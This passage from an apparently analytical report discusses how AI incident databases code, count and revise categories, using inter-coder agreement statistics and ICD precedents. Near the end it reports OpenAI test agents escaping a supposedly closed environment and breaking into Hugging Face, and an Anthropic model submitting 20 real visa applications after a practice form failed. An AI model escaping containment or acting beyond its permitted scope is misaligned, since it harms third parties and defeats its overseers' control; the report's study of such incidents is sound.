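A review by MITRE's staff of a subset of records for the 2022 and 2023 rankings also supports this. The staff used the most specific types they could find, and CWE CVE Benchmark's *Top25 2022, 2023 EDA* shows that the number of different labels rose from 242 to 481. The finer list helped classify well-described flaws but not the others, and 7.4% of the reviewed entries still ended up with insufficient information and another 5.1% with "unsure".

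Some of the entries with insufficient information had previously been coded under specific categories. MITRE moved over 300 vulnerabilities out of "Improper Privilege Management", which analysts had probably chosen because the reports mentioned privileges. It moved more than 100 out of "Exposure of Sensitive Information", where many reports described only the result of some other mistake. These changes improved the data even though they enlarged the residual category. Coders can always shrink a residual category by guessing, so a low percentage of "unspecified" entries doesn't by itself show that a database is good.

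Vague types with specific-sounding names remain a problem. In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) found that over 16% of the assigned types are ones that MITRE discourages or prohibits for labelling flaws. In one case, an encryption program sometimes reused a number it should have used only once, which could let an attacker recover a secret key. The catalogue has a type for that mistake, but the database labelled the flaw as exposure of sensitive information. Someone searching for the mistake by type would miss it, and nothing in the record shows that information is missing, as the label "Insufficient Information" would.

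Keeping the labels apart helps little if analysts merge them again. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) puts both labels into a single "not mapped" group, together with outdated types. For its 2022 ranking, MITRE left out every record whose only label was one of these two. MITRE later suggested that the vulnerabilities with no assigned type are probably distributed roughly like the rest, which is the assumption behind proportional redistribution. That assumption could easily be wrong here too. If companies that write in one programming language publish less detail than others, the mistakes typical of that language will rank too low.

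The NVD also has records with no label at all. Risk Based Prioritization's *CWE Counts* shows that these increased sharply in 2024, while the two residual labels have become much less common in recent years. The database's analysts have fallen behind. Poleg, who tracks their severity ratings, found that they rated over 90% of new vulnerabilities in early 2024 and about an eighth by mid-2026, as the number published tripled. A similar backlog in assigning types may well explain many of the missing labels. A shrinking residual category could then mean only that analysts are looking at fewer records. An AI incident database with a queue of uncoded reports should therefore calculate its "other" and "unspecified" shares from coded incidents only, and publish the size of the queue beside them.

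## How fine a division can coders apply reliably?

Splitting a large "other" category helps only if coders can tell the new categories apart. If one coder files the AI scribe incident under misinformation and another files it under privacy, the totals depend partly on who did the coding. Researchers check for this by having two people code the same cases independently and measuring how often they agree.

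### Measuring agreement

The plain percentage of matches can mislead, because even coders who guess will sometimes match. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 incidents involved physical injury. Each answers yes for half of them, and the two give the same answer for 90. If they had answered at random in those proportions, they would still have matched on about 50. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

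kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare categories. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) had two people label 300 records of how companies, courts and others responded to AI incidents. The two agreed on the label "conflict of interest protections" for 291 records (97%), but in 290 of those, neither had used it. Both used it for one record, and only one person used it for each of the other nine. They would have agreed on 96.4% of records by chance, so kappa was 0.17.

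Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled. If two coders label ten incidents and differ on two of them, the observed disagreement is 0.20. If half of their 20 labels are "privacy" and half are "injury", two labels drawn at random from the 20 would differ 53% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.53, or 0.62. Alpha also works with more than two coders and with missing labels.

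When a case can have several labels, researchers often measure agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels both coders chose divided by the number that either chose. If one coder picks "investigation" and "court action" and the other picks those two and "compensation", the index is 2/3, or 0.67. The index doesn't correct for chance agreement, but it isn't raised by the many labels that neither coder used.

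### Merging neighbouring categories

In an invented example, two coders sort 100 incidents into emotional distress, anxiety and physical injury. The rows show the first coder's choices and the columns show the second coder's.

| | Distress | Anxiety | Injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 14 | 10 | 1 |
| Anxiety | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| Injury | 1 | 1 | 48 |

The coders agree on 76 of 100 incidents, and kappa is 0.62. Of the 24 disagreements, 20 are between distress and anxiety. Merging those two categories into "psychological harm" raises agreement to 96 incidents and kappa to 0.92.

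Merging the wrong pair of categories doesn't help. If the editors combined anxiety with injury, raw agreement would rise from 76% to 78%, but kappa would fall to 0.41. The merger would remove a boundary that the coders applied well and keep the one they couldn't apply. So before editors shorten a list, they need a table like this one that shows where coders disagree.

Real coders have similar trouble. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children. Two coders independently labelled a random 150 of them. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode (how the system, or the people using or running it, went wrong). Kappa was 0.58 for a yes-or-no flag marking cases where the coders had to assume the worst plausible outcome. Krippendorff usually advises drawing firm conclusions only when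 alpha is above 0.80 and tentative ones when it is between 0.67 and 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues call their findings about failure modes provisional.

Coders agreed least when separating violations of contextual norms, such as a chatbot discussing adult topics with 13-year-olds, from failures to comply with regulation, and when separating improper use from malicious use. The study groups its failure modes into four families, and the two categories in each pair belong to the same family. Norm violations (398 incidents) and regulatory failures (227) make up almost half the collection, and a different pair of coders might have ranked them differently. The finding that deployment failures (779) far outnumber technical failures of the model (196) is probably more reliable, because moving a case from one kind of deployment failure to another doesn't change either total.

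### What makes a label easy to apply

Popchanovska and colleagues checked 300 records from a set of 6,893. A language model, GPT-5-mini, had assigned each record in the set up to five of 32 labels. The two people who checked the 300 worked from the same instructions as the model and didn't see its answers.

| Comparison | Jaccard index | Kappa | Identical sets of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 and person 2 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 27% |
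| Model and person 1 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 48% |
| Model and person 2 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 55% |

The model's labels agreed with each person's more than the two people's labels agreed with each other. For some labels, this is because the model used them more often than one person and less often than the other. For example, the first person applied "third-party system access" to 23 records, the model to 32 and the second person to 39. Replacing the model with a third person like these two would probably not have made the coding more consistent.

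The averages hide large differences between labels. Kappa between the two people was 0.91 for action by courts and police and 0.92 for market restrictions, such as removing an app from a store, but only 0.55 for "societal impact assessment" and 0.58 for "safety decision frameworks". A news story usually makes clear that somebody has sued, but coders must judge whether a company's promise amounts to a safety decision framework. A scheme can therefore use finer divisions where the categories correspond to visible events.

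Popchanovska and colleagues had also written definitions and rules for borderline cases, for example to separate restrictions on a system's features from limits on where people may use it. But the model and the two people saw only the names of the labels. Kappa for the two labels in this example was 0.71 and 0.67, and clear rules might have raised both values without any merging of labels.

### How much rules can do

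*Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10* (Vikström, Skånér and colleagues, 2007) reports how agreement between two coders changed as they added rules. The coders, a doctor and a specialist in health informatics, worked separately to match 972 ICD categories to concepts in SNOMED CT. They did this in three random batches and agreed on new rules between batches. They chose the same concept for 69% of the categories in the first batch and 83% in the last. Most of the gain seems to have come early, since the improvement from the second batch to the third was small enough to be due to chance.

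One main cause of the remaining disagreement was SNOMED CT's many closely related concepts. For a malformation of the digestive system, the coders could choose a congenital anomaly of the digestive "system", "tract" or "organ". Vikström and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably use concepts with no obvious clinical difference between them. This is a serious problem for giving every concept its own code, because a longer list will contain more concepts this similar.

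Broad categories weren't always easier, though. The Swedish list included 361 categories that each combined several ICD categories, and the coders agreed on 68% of these, compared with 82% of the rest. Categories beginning with "other" were also hard to match, as one would expect given the efforts to remove such concepts from SNOMED CT. A category that combines unlike things has no obvious single equivalent in a detailed vocabulary. Putting a patient into the broad category would have been easier than finding its equivalent.

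The trial also tested matching one list to another, which is simpler than coding a patient's record. Vikström and colleagues cite a study of published eye cases in which two doctors chose exactly the same SNOMED CT code only 43% of the time, and three doctors 35% of the time.

### Agreeing on the wrong category

High agreement shows that coders apply a scheme in the same way, but they may all be wrong. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, give some idea of how often this can happen. They had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 security risks or "out of scope". The models' vote placed 2,394 (36%) out of scope, including biased hiring tools and facial recognition errors.

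For each of 1,200 incidents, a human reviewer then assigned a label from the text alone, looked at the models' votes, and made a final decision. The reviewer overrode the models' consensus on 553 incidents (46%). The reviewer's first labels had differed from the consensus about 75% of the time, so the reviewer switched to the models' answer in at least roughly 350 cases. Some of those switches may have corrected careless first labels, and others may have been deference to the models. The project's author was the only reviewer, so nobody can tell which switches were which, or whether a second person would have made the same corrections.

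Accuracy varied widely by category. About 93% of the incidents that the models filed under prompt injection, in which hostile instructions hijack a language model, belonged there. For "vector and embedding weaknesses", a narrow class of attacks on the numerical indexes that some AI systems search, the figure was 13%. Three other categories overlapped: misinformation, the use of AI as a weapon, and attacks through images, video or sound. A deepfake video that spreads political lies fits all three. A rule that always put such videos under misinformation would make coders agree, much as WHO's rules do for cancer of the oesophagus, but analysts would have to remember that the totals for the other two categories exclude these videos.

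Coders can also agree because their instructions rule out the right answer. A separate classifier that Lambros and Wilson used as a baseline never assigned "out of scope", although about 38% of the reviewed incidents belonged there. Two copies of that classifier would agree perfectly while putting all those incidents under a risk that didn't apply.

Coders can also share errors because of the material they read. The people in Popchanovska and colleagues' study read lists of actions that a language model had extracted from news articles, rather than the articles themselves. A different model checked 375 of these statements against the articles and found 87% of them faithful. A mistake in the remaining 13% would have misled both people and the model in the same way.

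One of Popchanovska and colleagues' records describes an AI executive who answered a protest with "I heard your protest, thank you", and an engineer whom staff removed from the hall. The researchers concede that their categories fit such records poorly, but this one still got the label for denial and defensive action. The coding instructions allowed "other", yet only 67 of the 6,893 records (1%) had it as their sole label, perhaps because the model tended to assign a poorly fitting category instead.

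Agreement reached through discussion doesn't show that coders can apply categories reliably. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), two people coded 499 incidents and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. This catches slips, but it can't show whether another pair would have reached the same consensus. In a study of nursing notes that Vikström and colleagues describe, agreement was 58% at first, 68% after the coders corrected errors, and 93% after they talked. Only the 58% indicates how consistently new coders would work alone.

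There is less evidence of this kind for the MIT AI Incident Tracker. As Mylius described it in 2025, the tracker sends each incident to a language model twice. The model first summarises the reports, identifies the harms and assigns the risk categories. It then rates the severity of each harm using only the structured list from the first pass, because commentary in the original reports had skewed its ratings. Preliminary spot checks suggested that severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents, which would be about 320 of the tracker's 1,600. Differences were more common for harms such as differential treatment than for measurable harms such as financial loss.

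Those checks concerned severity, so they don't show how reliably the model chooses among the 24 subdomains. The tool does store a short justification for every decision, so a reader can see why it chose a category. Mylius advised treating trends in the data as illustrative until a fuller study had checked the coding.

### Too few cases to count

A fine division isn't useful if hardly any cases fall into each category, even when coders apply it perfectly. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, a count typically varies by about its square root through chance alone. For each of three divisions, the table spreads the tracker's 1,600 incidents evenly over the categories. The last division combines the 24 subdomains with the 13 types of harm and counts each incident under only one type of harm.

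| Division | Categories | Average count | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 7 | 229 | 15 (7%) |
| Subdomain | 24 | 67 | 8 (12%) |
| Subdomain and type of harm | 312 | 5 | 2 (44%) |

If a count rises from 67 in one period to 120 in the next, the increase of 53 is almost four times its typical random error of about 14, so chance is a poor explanation. A rise from 5 to 9 is also about 80%, but the increase of 4 is about the same size as its random error, which makes it too weak a basis for policy. The true errors are probably larger than these, because the calculation assumes more independence than real incidents have. One faulty product or one wave of press interest can produce many reports.

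If the 1,600 incidents were spread evenly over ten years, each of the 312 combinations would average half an incident a year, and about 60% would be empty in any given year. A year with no incidents in a combination would therefore be almost no evidence that the harm had stopped.

Incidents are spread unevenly, which favors the common categories over the rare ones. In Jiao and colleagues' study, 316 incidents involved the sexualization of a child, while 14 of the listed types of harm to individuals had no incidents. One of the empty types was "anxiety / distress", although the coders put 36 incidents under "emotional distress". Children were presumably anxious in some of those cases, and the list had two names for much the same thing.

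Coding errors also distort small categories the most. If only 5 of 1,600 incidents belong in a category, and coders find all 5 but also wrongly add 1% of the others, the category will contain about 21 incidents, 16 of which don't belong. The same error rate would barely affect a category with 400 true cases. This may partly explain why so few of the incidents labelled as vector and embedding weaknesses belonged there.

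The ICD-10 manual advises small countries to use broader groups or pool several years of data, and this would help AI databases too. Pooling keeps the fine categories but makes a sudden change harder to see, which is a drawback when AI products change every few months. With broader groups, changes show up sooner, but readers can't tell which kind of harm is growing.

WHO classifies poisonings and other harmful effects of substances at two levels of detail. Its ICD-11 list has 16 broad categories and, below them, 381 detailed ones. WHO kept the upper level short partly because the classification of injuries uses the list three times, for accidents, self-harm and cases of undetermined intent. A table of deaths therefore needs 48 rows for the broad categories, but would need 1,143 for the detailed ones. WHO also wanted the broad categories to be specific enough to be meaningful in a report,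 since some of the ICD-10 groups they replaced were so broad that their totals were hard to interpret.

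## Can the categories change without breaking the trend?

A list of categories can go out of date even when coders apply it perfectly. New kinds of incident pile up under "other" unless the editors revise the list, but then the totals from before and after the revision no longer measure the same thing. Sidhu and colleagues include this among the open problems of AI incident governance, asking how a list can stay meaningful as technology changes without "continual revision that breaks comparability over time". Their example is a list of AI methods from before the transformer, which would now put most incidents under "other".

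Suppose the editors of that list had added "language model" in 2023. A chart would show no language-model incidents up to 2022 and many afterwards. Part of the jump would be real, because far more people had started using chatbots. But some earlier incidents involving language models would still be coded as "other", and the chart couldn't show how many.

A list of harms should go out of date more slowly than a list of methods, because a broken arm is the same injury whatever software caused it. Even so, people who classify AI harms have already had to add new types, and WHO has been revising its list of diseases since 1948.

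### Changing some parts faster than others

WHO's main method is to make frequent updates to the parts of ICD-11 that barely affect the statistics, and only rare updates to the parts that affect them most.

| Part of ICD-11 | How often it changes | What a change can do to the totals |
|---|---|---|
| Index terms | Continuously | Little, since a new term usually points to an existing category |
| Codes longer than five characters | Every year, sometimes twice | Alters only the most detailed tables |
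| Four- and five-character codes | Every five years | Alters the figures that countries report internationally |
| Rules for coding deaths and illness | Every ten years | Can move many cases between categories at once |

The rules change most slowly because they can shift a total even when the list of categories stays the same. The old assumption that an unexplained aortic aneurysm was due to syphilis shifted the syphilis figures in this way.

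Between full revisions, WHO doesn't allow editors to change what a code means, reorder the list or move a category if its code would have to change. They keep obsolete terms, because some records may still use them. A new category goes at the end of its group, just before the residuals. If WHO gave Pseudomonas enteritis its own category, the ten specific categories for bacterial intestinal infections would keep their codes and meanings. The residual, 1A0Y, would keep its code and title but lose its Pseudomonas cases, which is the drift in meaning that Cimino objected to. So the rule against changing a code's meaning doesn't fully protect the residuals.

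WHO does make such changes easier to trace. Every release has a version identifier, which countries report along with their codes, and comes with tables of the differences from the previous version. Anyone who proposes a new category must explain how coders would classify the condition without it and estimate the effect on the statistics. These answers help committees apply the five tests for a new category. They are also a forecast of which existing total will fall and by roughly how much.

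The drawback is delay. WHO gathers proposals at the end of February, decides on them in October, and then allows at least nine months for translation and distribution. A condition that just misses one five-yearly version normally waits another five years for a four-character code. Full revisions can take much longer. ICD-10 came into effect in 1993 and ICD-11 in 2022. AI products change every few months, so an incident database that copied WHO's timetable exactly would be out of date much of the time.

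### A code waiting for a disease

WHO reserves codes for new diseases so that coders can record an epidemic without waiting for the next five-yearly version. A reserved code is useful only if hospital software already accepts it. *Chapter XXII*, the British National Health Service's copy of part of ICD-10, notes that new codes aren't always accessible in electronic systems during an emergency. WHO therefore added U07 and its subcategories to the list in advance, so that coders could use them as soon as it gave the instruction. One of them, U07.0, now covers vaping-related disorder, so the method works for more than infections.

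WHO declared the new coronavirus an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and its classification committee met the next day to discuss a code. WHO assigned U07.1, with the provisional title "2019-nCoV acute respiratory disease". On 11 February it announced the name COVID-19, and the title changed without the need for a new code.

In March, WHO added U07.2 for suspected cases in which no test had identified the virus. WHO's *Addition of code for Suspected COVID-19* (2020) also has new notes that exclude COVID-19 from the older categories for SARS and for coronavirus infections in general. Without these notes, some hospitals might have used the new code and others an older one for the same disease.

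The United States took longer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had planned to introduce U07.1 in its regular update on 1 October. On 18 March it brought the date forward to 1 April, a step that CDC's *New ICD-10-CM code for the 2019 Novel Coronavirus* (2020) calls "unprecedented". Until 1 April, American hospitals had to use other codes. A chart of only U07.1 in American insurance claims would show the epidemic beginning on that date, unless someone had recoded the earlier patients.

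The emergency codes also gave WHO time to learn which distinctions mattered. Nobody could have sensibly defined in January 2020 all the later additions that WHO (2024) lists: codes for a personal history of COVID-19, the condition that can follow it, an associated inflammatory syndrome, vaccination, and adverse reactions to a vaccine.

An AI incident database could reserve codes too, but somebody would have to decide when to use one. That was fairly easy for COVID-19, because laboratories had identified a virus and WHO had declared an emergency. If people gradually became dependent on chatbots, there might be no obvious time to start using a new code. The cases would probably stay under "other" or an older category until somebody read enough of them to notice the pattern.

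### Coding the same cases twice

When a list does change, statisticians can measure the effect by bridge coding, which means coding the same cases under the old list and the new one. The State of Michigan defines the resulting comparability ratio as follows:

comparability ratio = cases in the category under the new list / cases in it under the old list

In an invented example, the editors of an incident database narrow their definition of a privacy harm. Coders apply both definitions to the incidents of 2025 and find 40 privacy cases under the old one and 30 under the new one. In 2026 they use only the new definition and find 36 cases. Anyone comparing the published 40 with 36 would report a fall of 10%, but under the new definition the number rose from 30 to 36, or by 20%. The ratio of the two 2025 counts, 30/40 or 0.75, gives a rough correction for earlier years. If the old definition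 produced 32 cases in 2024, the comparable figure is about 24.

Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, estimated such ratios for the United States using a large subset of the death certificates filed in 1996, according to CDC's *ICD9 ICD10 comparability file documentation*. For septicaemia, an infection of the blood, the ratio was 1.19, so ICD-10 assigned 19% more deaths to it than ICD-9 did.

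The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* applies this method to the state's deaths. Multiplying the 1998 septicaemia count by 1.19 gives 379. The count for 1999, the first year under ICD-10, was 376. The unadjusted 1998 count must have been about 318, so without the ratio, septicaemia deaths would have seemed to rise by 18% in a year when they hardly changed.

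A comparability ratio describes only the net change. In the privacy example, the new list might keep 24 of the original 40 cases, drop 16 and bring in 6 from other categories. The ratio would still be 0.75, although 22 incidents had changed category. *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* uses 2,296,922 death records coded under both revisions to show how large this effect can be. Depending on the category, between 26% and 100% of the deaths assigned to it under one revision were also assigned to it under the other. Even if a category's total is stable, it may include different people, which matters to a researcher studying who dies of a disease.

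CDC also warns that a ratio for the whole population may not suit particular ages, races or sexes. Suppose 20 of the 40 privacy cases involved children and 20 involved adults, and the new list kept 18 of the children's cases and 12 of the adults'. The ratios would be 0.90 for children and 0.60 for adults. Using the overall ratio of 0.75 for both would make the adjusted earlier figures too low for children and too high for adults.

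Countries moving to ICD-11 face the same work again. Harb, Sinno and colleagues (2026) report in *Transitioning health data systems from International Classification of Diseases 10* that Lebanon's ratio of non-communicable to communicable disease was 3.4 with ICD-10 and 2.3 with ICD-11. A ministry that didn't code the same deaths under both revisions could mistake the effect of the new classification for a rise in communicable disease.

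Bridge coding can't produce a ratio for a category missing from the old list, because the calculation would divide by zero. Somebody has to reread the old cases to get earlier counts for the new category.

### Two revisions of AI taxonomies

The MIT AI Incident Tracker originally rated each incident for ten types of harm based on CSET's framework. It now uses 13, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know or believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

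The ICD counts each death under one cause, so a new category has to take its deaths from existing ones. The tracker rates every incident separately for each type of harm, so adding psychological harm need not change the number of incidents with severe physical harm. That number might still fall if the language model that codes the incidents used to record severe distress as physical harm because no other category fit better.

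Figures that combine the categories are less safe. With 13 types instead of 10, each incident gets 30% more ratings, so the average number of harms per incident could rise simply because there are more types to rate. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's description of the scale names the three additions but includes no comparison of ratings before and after the change.

Popchanovska and colleagues made a larger change to a taxonomy of responses to AI incidents. They started with an MIT list of 23 subcategories, built from 831 measures in published frameworks for reducing risk. To find gaps, they had a language model draft new taxonomies from the responses in news articles, then compared these drafts with the MIT list. They added nine subcategories, making 32. The additions cover responses such as court action, regulation, compensation and denial.

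| Database | All labels | Labels in the nine new subcategories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 4,218 | 1,556 | 36.9% |
| AIAAIC | 4,500 | 1,670 | 37.1% |
| OECD monitor | 15,276 | 6,403 | 41.9% |

The nine added subcategories make up 28% of the subcategories and received about 40% of the labels. This is good evidence that the old list poorly described what happens after an incident, at least as newspapers report it. Some of that high share comes from the method, since the researchers looked for common responses missing from the old list and then coded the same articles. They also tried the taxonomy on 50 other articles and found the additions useful, though some of those articles described incidents already in the databases.

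The shares don't show how many labels would have been "other" under the old list. Popchanovska and colleagues describe some additions as finer divisions of existing subcategories. Two of these, "incident investigation" and "training and support", account for 3,222 of the 9,629 new labels, or about a third. Under the old list, a coder might have put an investigation under "incident response" or "testing and auditing", so an analyst can't rebuild either old total by adding all the investigations back to it. Coding a few hundred records under both lists would have shown which old categories the investigations came from.

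### Can a language model recode everything?

Bridge coding uses a sample of cases partly because rereading every old death certificate would be expensive. AI incident archives are much smaller, and a language model can read them quickly. A database could recode its whole archive whenever the list changed and publish one series under the latest categories. It wouldn't need ratios to link old and new counts, and even a new category would have counts for earlier years. Popchanovska and colleagues designed their procedure so that others could rerun it with newer models.

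This is a strong argument for keeping the original reports, but a model can't recover facts that nobody wrote down. Suppose 20% of incidents each year cause psychological harm. If journalists mentioned it in a quarter of those cases in 2018 and in three-quarters in 2026, a perfect coder would find it in 5% of incidents in 2018 and 15% in 2026. The share would seem to have tripled, though only the reporting had changed.

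The choice of documents can also affect the trend. Popchanovska and colleagues used one article per incident, which for the AI Incident Database was the first report. If a victim sued a year later, that article couldn't mention the lawsuit. Reading every report on an incident would fix this, but older incidents have had longer to collect follow-up stories, so lawsuits might seem to decline in recent years. Some articles had also disappeared from the web or were inaccessible.

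The choice of model also clearly affects the codes. The three models that Lambros and Wilson used disagreed often enough for a chart of disagreements by pairs of categories. The instructions matter too. Under the first version of Popchanovska and colleagues' instructions, the model often counted general policies and preventive measures as responses to an incident. The final version counted only steps taken after the incident. A database that improved its instructions this way midway through a series would record fewer responses from then on.

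Running a model several times reduces the effect of random variation. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes classifying each incident three times and keeping the categories that appeared at least twice. If a model picks a category with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the category appears at least twice with probability 3p² − 2p³. That probability is 97% for a clear case with p = 0.9, but only 65% for a borderline case with p = 0.6. Repetition does not correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

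A consistent mistake distorts a trend less than a total, which is why Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) prefer trends in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. If a model misses a fifth of privacy cases every year, the total is too low, but the percentage change from year to year is right. If a new model codes only the new incidents, the share it misses may differ, which would distort the trend.

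Recoding every year with the new model restores the trend, but it changes figures already published, and readers will want to know why. In the privacy example, the old model might find 40 cases under the old list and 30 under the new list, while a new model finds 36 under the new list. The change of list has a ratio of 30/40, or 0.75, and the change of model has a ratio of 36/30, or 1.20. Multiplied together, they give 0.90. Someone who saw only the fall from 40 to 36 would miss that two sizeable effects had partly cancelled out. Language models make bridge coding cheaper, but to separate the two effects the database still has to run the old model on the new list before the provider withdraws that model.

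Somebody also has to check the results. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that its tool agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. This is encouraging, but an average across the archive doesn't show that the tool is equally accurate on old and new incidents. A newer model's training data may also include how an old case ended, which could affect its coding when it should rely only on the report. Ahmed et al. (2026) reviewed methods of translating between versions of the ICD and found that all of them relied on experts to check accuracy. Ahmed et al. leave the use of AI tools to future research.

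Recoding also requires access to the text of the reports. Mengesha and colleagues point out that companies' reports of serious incidents under the EU's AI Act go to different authorities, with no requirement to combine or publish them. California's law and New York's, which applies from 2027, don't require public disclosure of incident reports either. If these authorities published yearly totals and later changed their categories, outside researchers couldn't recode the earlier reports. The authorities themselves would have to code some reports under both the old and new categories and publish the ratios.

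## How AI incidents differ from cases of disease

WHO wrote its rules for counting deaths to suit a standard form that a doctor fills in when someone dies. Each form covers one death, and the family needs it before holding a burial. Few records of AI incidents are like this. Some of the differences make the ICD's categories harder to apply, while others affect only what people can conclude from the totals.

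### One death, one cause

Deaths are easy to count because each person dies once. Choosing a single cause is harder, but WHO has rules for it. In one of its examples, someone trips on a carpet, breaks a hip and dies of pneumonia. The doctor writes each event on its own line, above the event that caused it, and the coder selects the trip because it started the chain. The rules also cover badly completed certificates. If a doctor lists a headache and tooth decay as the main causes and mentions heart disease further down, the coder rejects tooth decay as unlikely to cause death and headache as too vague, and selects heart disease.

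An AI incident can have thousands of victims, several kinds of harm and several causes. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database (AIID) for cases in which chatbots encouraged American users to harm themselves, or failed to discourage them. They found 2 records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They then used a language model to estimate how many harms each record represented. The estimates added up to 2 harms for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

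Six of the 12 records from 2025 were about individual people, and three were about safety tests that had drawn harmful answers from chatbots. The other three described problems affecting many people, and two of them account for almost the whole increase in estimated harms. One was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. The number of records rose sixfold and the estimated number of harms at least 5,000-fold, but neither figure is a good measure of how much more dangerous chatbots became.

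This weakens one of the main arguments for residual categories, which is that they show readers how much a list leaves out. They do this in a table of deaths because the "other" row counts people. If a coder put two of the incident records under "other", the category would contain 17% of the records. It would contain nearly all the estimated harms if they were those two large records, but almost none if they were two of the individual cases.

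### Was the Hugging Face break-in one incident?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks in a closed environment that was supposed to have no internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models. The size of the event depends on whether one counts agents or actions. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, and Forkast, a trade news site, reports 17,000 actions.

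| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Organisations broken into | 1 |
| AI models behind the agents | 2 |
| Agents that joined the attack | about 700 |
| Actions the agents took | about 17,000 |
| People physically injured | 0 |

A table of deaths or injuries would leave out the break-in. AIID's editors would probably record it as one incident and attach later reports to it. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) could record it twice, because Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, just outside the monitor's four-day window for grouping articles.

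It is also unclear when the incident began. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* mentions that OpenAI's agents had been involved in a months-long breakout before the attack on Hugging Face. An editor could treat the breakout as the start of the same incident or as a separate one. Sidhu and colleagues list the general question as an open problem, since nobody has settled when an incident begins and ends or whether a recurring failure counts once or many times.

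The number of incidents is also unclear in a smaller case. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which one of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. A coder could count this as one incident, two (one for each month) or 20 (one for each application).

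When many people catch cholera from one well, epidemiologists count both the patients and the outbreak. An AI incident database could likewise count the visa applications as 20 cases in one outbreak, as long as it keeps the two counts in separate columns and never adds them together.

Choosing one cause for the break-in would be difficult too. OpenAI's researchers had turned off the filters that normally block risky cyber activity, the closed environment had a flaw, and the agents did something nobody had asked them to do. A committee could write a rule for choosing among these that is no more arbitrary than some of WHO's. But WHO's coders start from a form on which a doctor has already put the events in causal order, while a coder using news stories would have to work out the order first.

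### Who sends in the records

Where death registration works, it records nearly all deaths. WHO notes that the law requires a death certificate for burial and inheritance, so relatives have strong reasons to get one. People harmed by an AI system have no similar need for an incident report.

AIID depends on volunteers instead. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them (84%) from 123 named contributors. Most contributors apparently submit articles they happen to read, though some set up searches and alerts. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what those 123 people read.

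Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in AIID, compared with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's AIM. AIID counts near harms as incidents and the OECD mostly doesn't, so a fair comparison would include at least some of the hazards. That makes AIM between six and ten times as large as AIID, depending on how many hazards are counted.

In the search for self-harm cases, AIM had 77 matching records for 2025 and AIID had 12. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories from the AIM results, only three individual cases were left, fewer than the six in AIID. The two searches used different filters, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is a good reason not to assume that AIM's larger total is more complete or that AIID misses most of what AIM finds.

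An incident has to pass through six stages to get into either database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell somebody who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. If a conspicuous harm has an 80% chance of passing each stage, about 26% of such harms reach the database. If a less conspicuous one has a 50% chance, only about 1.6% do. The less conspicuous harms could then be ten times as common and still appear less often.

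Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking chatbot answer that spreads on social media to be recorded much more often than a credit-scoring system that penalises certain neighbourhoods in a country where few people speak English. The chatbot answer is dramatic and obviously involves AI, while people refused a loan because of the scoring system may never learn why.

The most serious difference for residual categories may be that an unfamiliar AI harm may never reach a coder, because nobody recognised it as an AI harm. A person who dies of an unknown disease still gets a death certificate, so the death enters the statistics and a coder can put it under "other" or "unspecified". A small "other" category in a death register is therefore some evidence that the list covers most causes of death, but in an incident database it could also mean that unusual cases were never recorded.

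### Harm without a denominator

Health departments calculate death rates by dividing deaths by population, which usually comes from a census. For AI, the equivalent of population is exposure, meaning the amount of opportunity for harm, which can be measured by the number of users or conversations. Companies rarely publish these figures. Without them, a rise in reported incidents could mean that a system has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists have become more interested in it.

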